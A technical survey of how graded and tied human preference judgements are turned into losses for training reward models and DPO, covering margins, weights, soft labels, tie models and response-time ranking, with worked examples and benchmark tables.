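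The chatbots' scores hardly differed. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points and the Arena Hard scores have margins of error of nearly 3 points, so neither test can rank the three losses.

Data cleaning mattered about as much as the weights. When the researchers kept the 10% of pairs on which raters disagreed most, their best weighted model fell from 93.7 to 92.7, the same score as the plain loss on the cleaned data. They also tried the weighted loss on pairs whose grades came from the gap between two separate helpfulness ratings rather than from a direct comparison. This model scored 92.9, compared with 93.0 for the model it started from.

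In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues call RewardBench no longer relevant, because top reward models score above 95% on it and some features of the text give away the answer. In the mathematics prompts, for example, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it after a heading.

Wang and colleagues suggested two reasons why weights might beat margins. The first is that a high margin loss could push the model away from a correct prediction. If raters say "much better" and the model gives the right response a lead of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. But the gradient on that pair points towards a larger lead, so the harm could only be indirect, if fitting that pair made predictions on others worse. The second reason is that raters make fewer mistakes when one response is much better, so a loss that relies more on those pairs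 should be less affected by errors. This fits Meta's finding that raters agree more often about clearly different responses. But a weight of 3 also triples the effect of a strong grade that is mistaken.

### Soft labels and finite targets

Apple's 2024 report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes reward models trained on the same four grades as Llama 2, with a soft label p in place of a plain win:

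−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The value of p is 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". The push is p − σ(d), and it reaches zero when σ(d) = p, or

d = log [p/(1 − p)].

The target leads for the four grades are therefore 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. When the lead exceeds its target, the push turns negative and moves the scores closer together. The next table compares the losses at four leads. A negative lead means the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

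| Grade and loss | d = −3 | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any grade, plain loss | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Strongest grade, margin 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Strongest grade, weight 3 | 2.86 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Strongest grade, soft label 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| "Slightly better", margin 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| "Slightly better", weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
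| "Slightly better", soft label 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.24 |

Of the three methods, only soft labels make a weak grade evidence that the difference is small. With a margin or a weight, training on a "slightly better" pair still pushes the score gap to be as large as possible, only less strongly. Soft labels also give the gap a finite target, which prevents scores from growing without limit under separation. Nvidia's best reward model, which combined weights with a step that extrapolated the network's parameters, gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

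Setting soft labels by hand assumes that each grade corresponds to a known probability that a rater prefers the chosen response. Developers could measure this probability by asking for a second judgement of each pair. In the small study that repeated comparisons after three days, raters preferred the chosen response again in 74% of "much better" pairs and 59% of "slightly better" pairs, compared with Apple's 95% and 75%. The difference could come from the raters, the responses or the small sample, but it shows that plausible numbers can be quite wrong for a particular dataset.

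Even an accurate p can make the scores too close together. When raters choose the more detailed answer in nine out of ten similar comparisons, plain labels give it a lead of 2.20. If every choice gets a soft label of 0.85, the average target for the detailed answer is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, and its fitted lead falls to 1.27. The 10% of contrary choices already reflect the noise in the judgements, so using soft labels counts it twice.

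Apple reports that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margins, but its account of the reward model gives no figures for the comparison. It also reports that accuracy improved with an added loss term for predicting raters' separate marks for truthfulness, harmlessness, length and instruction-following. By contrast, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels on ambiguous pairs did not help a reward model tell similar responses apart, while a margin helped slightly, so the researchers used a margin for all their data.

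Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these losses is based on a model of how people choose a grade, and that developers must set the numbers by hand and retune them whenever the scale changes. This objection applies most to the weights, because a margin at least resembles a cut-point and a soft label is a probability that a developer could check.

### When raters disagree

The choice of loss can decide which response wins. Suppose 70% of raters find A slightly better than B, and 30% find B much better than A. With weights of 1 and 3, the total for A is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the total for B is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The loss is

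−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.9 log σ(−d),

where d is now A's lead, and it is lowest at d = log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. B wins, although most raters prefer A.

The other losses give different results for the same group. The last row of the table shows a simpler method, which keeps strong preferences and discards slight ones.

| Loss | Push of a strong vote relative to a slight one, at equal scores | A's fitted lead |
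|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.85 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 1.3 | 1.31 |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Strong preferences only | slight votes have no push | B ahead, with no finite limit |

B wins when the gradient from a strong vote is more than 7/3 (about 2.33) times as large as that from a slight one. Margins give a result close to a simple majority count, because no pair's gradient can exceed 1 in size. They also enlarge the majority's lead, even though the minority holds all the strong preferences.

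Whether B's higher score is a fault depends on what the score should mean. If σ(d) is meant to predict how often people choose A, the weighted model is wrong, because it predicts 44% when the true figure is 70%. Someone who wants the score to represent total benefit could accept the result. If the 30% noticed a dangerous medical error in A and the 70% cared about spelling, most people would want B to score higher. Nvidia's instructions, which reserve "slightly better" for equally correct responses, make this kind of case more likely.

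But adding up strengths requires that "much better" means the same thing to different people. If the 30% use strong words for ordinary differences of taste, each of them gets three votes only because of their wording. Raters who knew about the rule could also win more often by exaggerating. The weighting is a defensible choice about how to combine people's preferences, but nobody derived the ratio of 3 to 1 from the raters, and A would have won with a ratio of 2 to 1.

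Nvidia's filter for widely spread grades would remove most such examples, but the same conflict can still arise across pairs. Raters may slightly prefer short answers on 70 prompts and strongly prefer long ones on 30 similar prompts. A reward model that can't distinguish the two groups will then favour long answers if trained with the weights and short ones if trained with the plain loss.

### Llama 3 and later practice

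Meta dropped its margin a year after introducing it because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the researchers saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling". They still collected four grades, but trained only on pairs in which the chosen response was "significantly better" or "better", in effect giving the top two grades a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. For some prompts, people also edited the chosen response to improve it, and the model learned to rank the edited version first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

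One possible reason for the diminishing returns is that, as Meta's chatbot improved, a growing share of the Llama 2 comparisons were graded "negligibly better", which had a margin of zero, and fewer received the grade with the largest margin. With more data, a reward model can also learn the size of a difference without the grades, if similar pairs occur often enough.

Filtering by grade also changes the scale. For the first goldfish poem, with δ = 1 and the seven grades used earlier, raters answer "better" or "much better" 37.8% of the time and "worse" or "much worse" 7.6% of the time. If a developer keeps only these answers and trains with the plain loss, the fitted lead is log(37.8/7.6) = 1.60 instead of 1. The filter removes many unreliable labels, but it also removes evidence that the two poems are close.

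*Skywork-Reward* (2024) trained reward models on 80,000 selected pairs and found that the plain Bradley–Terry loss did best overall among the loss functions it compared.

Published practice remained mixed in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia continued to collect grades for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and left pairs with an average grade of zero out of reward-model training. In 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues still described margins, weights and soft labels as the main existing ways to use grades. Lambert reports that almost everyone discards the grades. He also calls data collection and processing the most opaque part of training after the initial language model, and few developers publish both their human preference data and how they collected it. His report is therefore better evidence about open models than about what the largest companies do with their grades.

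## 2024: Grades read as shares of the population, and ties in reward models

Apple chose its soft labels by hand. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the same loss to train reward models, but defined the labels by population preference. They replaced Apple's label with a number Z between 0 and 1 for each grade. For every pair of responses, the average of Z over raters must equal p, the share of the population that prefers the first response. The average loss is then lowest where σ(d) = p, where d is the first response's score minus the second's.

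For binary choices, this unbiasedness assumption adds nothing. If we ask a randomly chosen person which response is better and record 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the average is p by definition. If a tie counts as 0.5, the assumption is that the share of wins plus half the share of ties equals p. Liu, Pan and colleagues call the assumption the "wisdom of the crowd", after a 1907 report by Francis Galton on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

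Errors in guessing an ox's weight can cancel because some people guess too high and others too low. Raters who assume that everyone shares their taste all err toward their group's taste, and hiring more raters from the same group doesn't correct that.

### From a share to a grade

Suppose the share p lies between two available values, a and b. A rater is unbiased if they give b with probability (p − a)/(b − a) and a otherwise. With the values 0, 0.5 and 1, a share of 0.8 becomes a tie (0.5) with probability 0.4 and a win (1) with probability 0.6, so the average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8.

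Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that every unbiased way of grading is a mixture of such two-point rules. For p = 0.8, the only other rule gives 80% wins and 20% losses. An equal mixture of the two gives 70% wins, 20% ties and 10% losses. The assumption therefore allows any tie rate from 0 to 40%, whereas a cut-point model would predict a single rate.

If the assumption holds, the average label equals the share of people who prefer the response, so this approach avoids the double counting that brings scores closer together under Apple's labels. To make the assumption hold, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

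That instruction changes what a grade measures. Fixing a spelling mistake would earn the same top grade as replacing dangerous medical advice, because nearly everyone would approve of both.

Well-informed raters would also break the assumption. On a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, everyone who knew that p was 0.8 would choose 0.75, the nearest value, so the fitted difference would be log 3 = 1.10 instead of log 4 = 1.39. For their grades to average 0.8, a fifth of them would have to choose 1 instead.

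### Why finer labels should help

The loss is a straight line in Z, so its average depends only on the average of Z. With unlimited data, any two unbiased scales lead to the same reward model. The advantage of finer grades is confined to limited data, and Liu, Pan and colleagues measure it with Rademacher complexity, which describes how easily a family of models can fit noise. Give each of n training pairs a random sign εᵢ, +1 or −1, and find the scoring function h in the family that makes the signed sum of losses largest. The complexity is the average result,

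R = (1/n) E[ max_h Σ εᵢ ℓ(Zᵢ, h) ],

where ℓ is the loss on pair i. A standard theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − η, the true average loss of every model in the family is at most its training loss plus 2R + √(log(1/η)/n). A smaller R therefore gives a tighter guarantee.

The proof compares a fine label with a coarse one made by adding randomness to it. At p = 0.8, tossing a fair coin for each tie turns the three-valued label into a binary one with a win probability of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The average of the coarse label, given the fine one, is the fine label. For any fixed signs, the signed sum is linear in each label, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. By Jensen's inequality, adding randomness that leaves the mean of the input unchanged can't lower the average value of a convex function. The coarse label's complexity is therefore at least as large as the fine label's.

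Under the unbiasedness assumption, the theorem's ordering runs from binary labels to the exact share p, with every other scale in between. A five-grade scale ranks above a three-grade scale only if the three-grade labels are a randomised version of the five-grade ones, so not every five-grade scale ranks above every three-grade scale. The theorem doesn't quantify the reduction in complexity.

### Half-wins under a cut-point model

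The population-share model and the cut-point model imply different values for a tie. Take an ordered logit with cut-points at ±1 and a pair with δ = 2. The rater prefers the first response with probability σ(1) = 73.1%, prefers the second with probability σ(−3) = 4.7%, and declares a tie with probability 22.2%. Scoring these answers 1, 0 and 0.5 gives an average of 0.842. But without a tie option, a rater who followed the sign of the impression would choose the first response σ(2) = 88.1% of the time. Training on these biased labels recovers a difference of log(0.842/0.158) = 1.67 instead of 2.

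The average label is [σ(δ − 1) + σ(δ + 1)]/2, the mean of two logistic curves shifted apart. This average is flatter in the middle than a single logistic curve. Replacing the label values 0, 0.5 and 1 with other numbers doesn't make the average equal σ(δ), because no weighted sum of the two shifted curves equals σ(δ) at every δ.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the bias for any tie constant θ in Rao and Kupper's model, whose cut-points are ±log θ:

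fitted difference = δ + log { [2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−δ)] / [1 + θ² + 2θe^(−δ)] }.

The added term always moves the difference towards zero, by at most log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)]. The table applies the formula to several values of θ. The second row, with θ = e, is the example above.

| θ | Cut-points | Equal responses tie | Fitted for δ = 0.5 | Fitted for δ = 2 | Fitted for δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.69 | 33% | 0.45 | 1.83 | 3.78 |
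| 2.72 | ±1.00 | 46% | 0.40 | 1.67 | 3.58 |
| 5 | ±1.61 | 67% | 0.28 | 1.30 | 3.08 |
| 10 | ±2.30 | 82% | 0.17 | 0.88 | 2.47 |

The bias preserves the order of the responses but shrinks small differences between their scores proportionally more than large ones, so multiplying the scores by a constant can't correct it. RLHF also depends on the sizes of the scores, so the bias reduces the reward for improvement, especially in close cases. Fang and colleagues also use wins plus half the ties to define strong stochastic transitivity for models with ties.

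Liu, Ge and Zhu were concerned instead with existing binary datasets. They assume that a rater who sees no difference, but has to choose, picks at random. The forced choices then have the same average as half-wins and the same bias. But a rater might instead follow a faint impression, in which case there would be no bias. Asking raters to choose after they have declared a tie would help to show which they do. At δ = 2 with cut-points at ±1, raters who follow their impressions would pick the better response in 68% of their ties, compared with 50% for raters who guess.

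The proposed correction is also flawed, because it subtracts the bias from the model's score difference before calculating the loss. When a response is ahead, the bias is negative, so subtracting it enlarges the lead used in the loss, which makes the fitted difference smaller. In the example, the published algorithm would lower the fitted difference from 1.67 to 1.38, further from the true value of 2. Shrinking the model's difference inside the loss would raise the fitted difference, as intended.

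The correction nevertheless did well in tests on Anthropic's public comparisons of chatbot answers. It raised the test accuracy of a 160-million-parameter DPO model from 53.3% to 55.8% with θ = 2, 60.4% with θ = 5 and 59.6% with θ = 10. All four figures are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test of about 240 pairs and a standard error of about three points. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model with θ = 5, two AI judges preferred the corrected version to plain DPO in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons they decided. These gains probably did not come from removing the bias.

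### A simulated crowd

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested their theory on a public collection of 77,016 preference pairs. They took the shares from a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on those same pairs. The model's raw score differences implied near-unanimity on most pairs, so they divided them by 6.67, which moved the most common shares to between 0.6 and 0.7. They chose this divisor partly because two datasets with graded scores contain many weak preferences. They then drew labels from each share with the two-point rule, using the values 0, 0.5 and 1 for three levels and 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for five.

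The table shows the average accuracy over five training runs for two small models, Llama (one billion parameters) and Gemma (two billion). "Familiar" pairs come from the same collection as the training data, and "new" pairs come from RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, familiar | Llama, new | Gemma, familiar | Gemma, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
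| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On new pairs, the gains were well above the variation between runs, which was at most 0.3 points for Llama and 1.1 for Gemma. Most of the improvement came from adding the third level. On familiar pairs, no label improved accuracy by more than about half a point, roughly the spread between runs.

The advantage also depended on the loss. With a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred response scores at least 2 higher, Llama's accuracy on new pairs rose only from 75.8% with binary labels to 76.2%, 76.6% and 78.0% with increasingly fine labels. Runs with three levels differed by up to 1.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from binary to three-level labels could be chance.

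The researchers generated the labels in these experiments from the unbiasedness assumption instead of collecting human grades, so the labels satisfy that assumption by construction. The two-point rule also gives them unusually little noise. The next table uses a pair with a share of 0.65 as an example. Its last column gives the number of binary labels needed to estimate the share as precisely as one label of each kind.

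| Labels | Possible values | Labels favouring the less popular response | Equivalent binary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 (35%) or 1 (65%) | 35% | 1 |
| Three levels | 0.5 (70%) or 1 (30%) | none | 4.3 |
| Five levels | 0.5 (50%) or 0.8 (50%) | none | 10.1 |
| Exact share | 0.65 | none | no limit |

The simulated raters with three or five levels never prefer the less popular response, although 35% of the population does and human raters sometimes do. In the ordered logit, an answer about this pair gives at most as much information as about 1.5 binary choices, however many grades the scale has. The experiments show that reward models learn better from less noisy labels, but giving human raters more grades could help much less than it did with the simulated raters.

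Liu, Pan and colleagues also varied the proportion of ties among 32,768 training pairs.

| Ties in the training data | Llama, familiar | Llama, new | Gemma, familiar | Gemma, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| All | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

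They conclude that including some ties in training helps, but their results support this only on familiar pairs. On new pairs, ties help in some cases and hurt in others, and several of the differences are no larger than the spread between runs. Training on ties alone fails because the model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

Ties had a much clearer effect on the size of the score differences. With no ties, Gemma's loss on held-out pairs was 6.48, far above the 0.69 it would have had from scoring every response equally. A loss that high means the model assigned very large score differences, some of them in the wrong direction. With 25% ties, the loss fell to 0.60. Tied pairs train the model to keep two scores close, which wins alone never do.

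### Ties in direct preference optimization

Two months before that paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, had put Rao and Kupper's and Davidson's models into DPO. They fixed the tie parameters so that two equal responses would tie half the time. In Rao and Kupper's model this means θ = 3. With d as the difference between DPO's implicit rewards, a win then has the loss −log σ(d − 1.10), the same as a constant margin of 1.10. A tie has the loss

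−log [8 σ(d − 1.10) σ(−d − 1.10)].

The loss for a tie is lowest at d = 0, so training on a tie moves the two rewards closer together. At d = 2, the gradient of this loss with respect to d has a magnitude of 0.67.

At the chosen setting, Davidson's version is equivalent to two independent Bradley–Terry contests, each with half the difference d, in which one win apiece counts as a tie. The probability is σ(d/2)² for a win, σ(−d/2)² for a loss, and 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2) for a tie. When a tie is observed, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to d is smaller, with magnitude 0.23 at d = 2.

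For translation, Chen and colleagues had a language model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained an ordinary DPO model and treated the pair with the smallest reward difference for each post as a tie. Ties made up half of the translation data and about 15% of the summary data.

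Ordinary DPO requires one response in each pair to be labelled as preferred, even when the two are tied. Adding tied pairs to its training data made the resulting translations and summaries worse at almost every distance from the starting model. The two new versions avoided this loss when trained on the same ties, and they performed about as well as DPO trained only on pairs with a clear preference while staying closer to the starting model.

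The explanation is that, in DPO's own solution, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. At p = 0.5 the factor is 1, so a tie leaves the original odds unchanged. This also applies to ordinary DPO, which stayed closer to the starting model when its data included ties.

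When DPO was trained only on clear pairs with β = 0.1, its reward differences on tied pairs of held-out Chinese–English translations averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. The model therefore strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations, more or less at random. Adding ties to ordinary DPO's training data reduced the standard deviation to 4.8. It was 2.0 in the Davidson version and 1.3 in the Rao–Kupper version.

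Chen and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper formula to sort held-out pairs into clear and tied. The model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. The model trained with a loss based on the same formula correctly classified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. These tests measure agreement with the metric that defined the ties, so they don't establish that people would find the same translations equally good.

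In the published version of the paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to Chen's conference slides, a tie in the mathematics data was a random pair of solutions to a problem that the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts, and the gain came from preserving correct answers. Ties chosen this way are less arbitrary than ties defined by a small gap on a metric, though two correct solutions can still differ in clarity.

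Liu, Ge and Zhu used two large language models to label ties, meaning pairs of equally good responses, in Anthropic's dataset. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labelled 847 as ties and the other 3,553. Because ties were rare, the researchers trained on smaller sets with a higher share of them. Their tie-aware DPO outperformed ordinary DPO by a margin that grew with the share of ties and was largest when every pair was a tie.

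That last result supports leaving ties out of DPO as much as it supports modelling them. When DPO training begins, the model hasn't yet changed from its starting version, so d = 0 for every pair. The slope of the tie loss is zero at d = 0, so a tie-aware model trained only on ties never changes. It beat ordinary DPO because ordinary DPO had become worse by learning from arbitrary differences. The paper lists the absence of ties labelled by people as its main limitation.

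*TODO* (2024) introduced another extension of the Bradley–Terry model with ties and reported that this extension consistently outperformed DPO. The paper left training separate reward models to future work.

### Choosing the tie parameter

Cheng, Ma and colleagues trained a reward model for generated videos in *Reward Lightning* (July 2026), using Rao and Kupper's formula for ties with the tie constant fixed at 5. This value implies that two equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time.

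For pairs from the model that Cheng and colleagues wanted to improve, five annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 on how well it followed the prompt, its motion and its visual quality. The first two ratings counted double, and a pair was labelled a tie if the totals differed by at most one point. A video that was one level better only in visual quality therefore tied, while one that was one level better only in motion won. The reward model agreed with people's judgements on 72.2% of comparisons in one benchmark, ties included, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier model. Cheng and colleagues tested several parts of their design separately but not the value 5, so its contribution is unknown.

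The choice of constant can change the fitted difference considerably. Suppose raters call equal videos tied a third of the time, so the right constant is 2, and the true difference between two videos is 1. Raters then prefer the better one 58% of the time, tie 27% of the time and prefer the worse one 16% of the time. Fitting these answers with the constant fixed at 5 gives a difference of about 1.7, because a constant of 5 predicts too many ties and only a larger difference between the videos can lower that prediction.

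Liu, Pan and colleagues object to tie models partly because the constant is one more setting to tune. They also argue that a reward model needs to capture only the general direction of people's preferences, not the chance of a tie, which matters more in predicting football results. They add that five grades would require three constants, which would have to be tuned together.

The count is too high, because symmetry leaves a five-grade scale with only two free cut-points. Their own method also requires choosing a number for "slightly better", which is 0.75 in their suggested instructions and 0.8 in their experiments. If raters don't follow the instructions, that number is as arbitrary as a tie constant.

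Nor does anyone have to tune the constant by hand. Cattelan estimated one from the Vienna students' answers. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, do something similar with comparisons by a language model. The model names the features on which two items differ, such as the experience described in two job applications, and says which item is stronger on each. If it doesn't mention a feature, that counts as evidence that the items are close on it. The probability of no mention is

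1 / [1 + e^γ (e^Δ + e^(−Δ))],

where Δ is the difference between the items on that feature. This has the shape of Davidson's formula for a tie. Arnaudo and colleagues estimate γ for each feature by penalised maximum likelihood, along with the items' scores and the language model's bias towards whichever item comes first. For a single feature, they prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of items grows, provided every pair is compared.

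Afsharrad and colleagues make the same reply for reward models, where the cut-points become parameters that training adjusts along with the network.

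## 2025 to 2026: Strength inferred from response times, agreement and quality levels

Margins, weights, soft labels and learned cut-points all require a rater to report a grade. Kaufmann and colleagues propose instead inferring strength from information that comes with the choices, such as how long a rater took to answer or how much several raters agreed. They argue that grading takes extra effort and that people may be poor judges of their own mental states, including how strongly they prefer something. According to Whitfill and Slocum, earlier work on AI training avoided numerical feedback for similar reasons, and also because different people might use the numbers differently.

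### Why a fast answer may be a strong one

Psychologists explain the link between speed and strength with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two items moment by moment and answers when the running total reaches a threshold for one of them. The total drifts at a rate proportional to the utility difference δ, so a large difference usually produces a quick answer. If both thresholds are equally far from the starting point, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In units where the first item wins with probability σ(δ), the average decision time is

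(2/δ) tanh(δ/2)

times the average for two equal items. This is 0.48 at δ = 4 and 0.39 at δ = 5, a drop of 18% over a range where the win rate hardly changes. Response times should therefore help most with lopsided pairs.

Real response times also depend on the length of the text and the rater's reading speed, caution, tiredness and boredom. A slow reader who takes four seconds might have a stronger preference than a fast reader who takes three. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, therefore compares times only within groups of similar judgements, usually those of a single rater, and uses only the order of the times.

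### Ranking comparisons instead of responses

The method has four steps:

1. Put each rater's comparisons in a separate group.
2. Write each comparison with the preferred response first, so that its utility difference s should be positive.
3. Sort the comparisons in each group from the fastest answer to the slowest, and add an anchor with a fixed value of zero at the end.
4. Train the reward model to make the resulting rankings as probable as possible.

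The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It builds a ranking from the top, choosing each entry from those that remain with probability

e^s / (sum of e^s over the remaining entries).

Suppose a rater answers three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and the reward model gives them differences of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. The fastest comparison comes first with probability 5.47/(5.47 + 2.72 + 1.65 + 1) = 50%. The next comes second with probability 51%, and the slowest ranks above the anchor with probability 62%, so the whole ranking has a probability of 16%. Swapping the differences of the fastest and slowest comparisons would lower this to 4% but leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, because that loss doesn't depend on which comparison has which difference.

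If a group has only one comparison, the ranking contains just that comparison and the anchor. The ranking's probability is then e^s/(e^s + 1) = σ(s), which is the Bradley–Terry model. A developer can therefore mix timed and untimed comparisons by putting each untimed one in its own group.

Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, which shows that a complete ordering of utility differences determines the utilities up to an origin and a unit, provided the set of items is rich enough. In principle, a ranking of differences can therefore reveal distances even when a rater's choices are perfectly consistent. However, the theorem requires the true ordering, and response times give only a noisy version of it within each group.

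The ranking loss also changes the score differences when response times contain no information. Suppose a group contains two comparisons, 75% of people prefer the first response in each, and the order of the times is random. The Bradley–Terry loss fits a difference of 1.10 to each comparison, while the ranking loss fits about 0.70. This shrinkage could improve a reward model that exaggerates differences, so a fair test must compare training on real times with training on shuffled ones.

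### Measuring distance

Accuracy can't show whether a reward model has learned preference strength, because it measures only whether each predicted difference has the right sign. If three responses have true utilities of 0, 1 and 9, a model that scores them 0, 1 and 2 gets every comparison right, even though it puts the second and third responses 1 apart instead of 8.

Kaufmann and colleagues therefore introduced the Pearson distance correlation. For randomly chosen pairs of items X and X′, it is the ordinary correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the difference:

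Corr( |u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)| ),

where u is the true utility and û the model's score. In the example, the true distances are 1, 8 and 9 and the predicted ones are 1, 1 and 2, which gives a correlation of 0.60. Scores of 0, 2 and 18 would give 1, since the measure ignores the origin and unit. So would scores of 0, −1 and −9, which get every comparison wrong. The measure is meant to accompany accuracy, not replace it.

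Its designers also wanted a value of zero to mean that a model had learned nothing about distance, even if it ordered every pair correctly. They demonstrated this by shuffling the sizes of the differences among pairs while keeping their signs, but generally no set of scores could produce the shuffled differences. If A is above B and B is above C, the distance from A to C must be the longest of the three, so a correct order already gives some information about distance. For normally distributed utilities, a model that had learned only the order and spaced the items evenly by rank would have a correlation of about 0.94. A value above zero is therefore not evidence that a model has learned more than the order, and a model can raise its correlation just by making fewer ordering mistakes.

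### Simulated response times

In the first experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues simulated the choices, response times and true utilities. They ran 100 trials per condition, each with 50 training comparisons divided among five simulated raters who worked at very different speeds. The raters either made no mistakes or chose according to a Bradley–Terry or drift-diffusion model, and under both models they chose the worse item about 8% of the time. The shuffled-times column shows results for ResponseRank after the researchers randomly reassigned the response times. Each cell shows accuracy, followed by the distance correlation.

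| Simulated rater | Bradley–Terry loss | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 77.7%, 0.53 | 82.1%, 0.67 | 69.0%, 0.27 |
| Bradley–Terry | 76.9%, 0.53 | 80.8%, 0.68 | 67.3%, 0.26 |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3%, 0.50 | 77.7%, 0.56 | 67.2%, 0.23 |

ResponseRank matched the final accuracy of the Bradley–Terry loss with 61% to 83% of the data, depending on the simulated rater. Training with shuffled response times did worse than training without them, so the improvement came from the information in the times and not from the shape of the loss.

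It is less clear that ResponseRank learned distances in particular. Trained on 60% of the data from the rater who made no mistakes, it had an accuracy of 77.5% and a correlation of 0.54. A model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on all the data had 77.7% and 0.53. The two methods match about as closely for the other raters. At equal accuracy, ResponseRank's distances were hardly better than those of a model trained without response times. The response times improved the model overall, and the distances improved as part of that.

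Grouping comparisons by rater was essential in these simulations. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tables, a version that ranked all raters' comparisons together was four to six points less accurate than Bradley–Terry, although they describe it as slightly better. When the artificial raters all worked at the same speed, grouping made little difference for two of the three kinds of rater.

The simulations also included a method that converts each response time directly into a utility difference. It was slightly more accurate than ResponseRank, at 83.2% against 81.5%, when the raters made no mistakes, worked at the same speed and followed its assumed formula exactly. When raters differed in speed, its accuracy fell to 64.2%, a large loss that ResponseRank avoids by using only the order of the times.

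### Real times, grades and agreement

The study's only human strength signals come from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged pairs of chatbot responses. Four people judged each of its 10,461 pairs and said whether their preference was clear or slight. Kaufmann and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on one randomly chosen judgement per pair and repeated the training 30 times for each signal. The table gives scores on two benchmarks whose prompts come from outside MultiPref.

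| Training method | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| ResponseRank, random order | 47.7 | 76.3 |
| ResponseRank, response times | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| ResponseRank, agreement | 55.6 | 80.0 |

Real response times were no better than a random order, and both were about five points worse than the plain loss on RewardBench 2. The recorded time included not just the choice but also marking helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and writing a justification. For a typical rater, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement among the four raters. Times from a task where raters only choose might work better, but the study doesn't test this.

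Using stated strength improved on the Bradley–Terry loss by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). With only two grades, a ranking can rarely contain more than one clear and one slight preference. Slight preferences were more common, so a third of the comparisons were left unpaired and contributed only an ordinary Bradley–Terry term.

Agreement gave the only convincing gain, three points on RewardBench 2. The agreement score for a pair adds 1 for each clear vote and 0.5 for each slight vote in favour of the chosen response, subtracts the same amounts for votes against it, and divides the total by four. Four slight votes in favour therefore score 0.5, as do two clear votes and one slight vote in favour with one slight vote against. Kaufmann and colleagues' agreement score partly measures stated strength, so this result is also evidence that grades are useful when a developer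 combines several of them.

Agreement also takes more judgements to collect. Using it, ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the Bradley–Terry loss, but each pair needed four raters instead of one, so it used 2.8 times as many judgements overall. The result mainly helps developers who already have several ratings per pair. They could also turn the agreement score into a soft label, but in this study that raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ResponseRank's ranking seems to have made better use of the same information.

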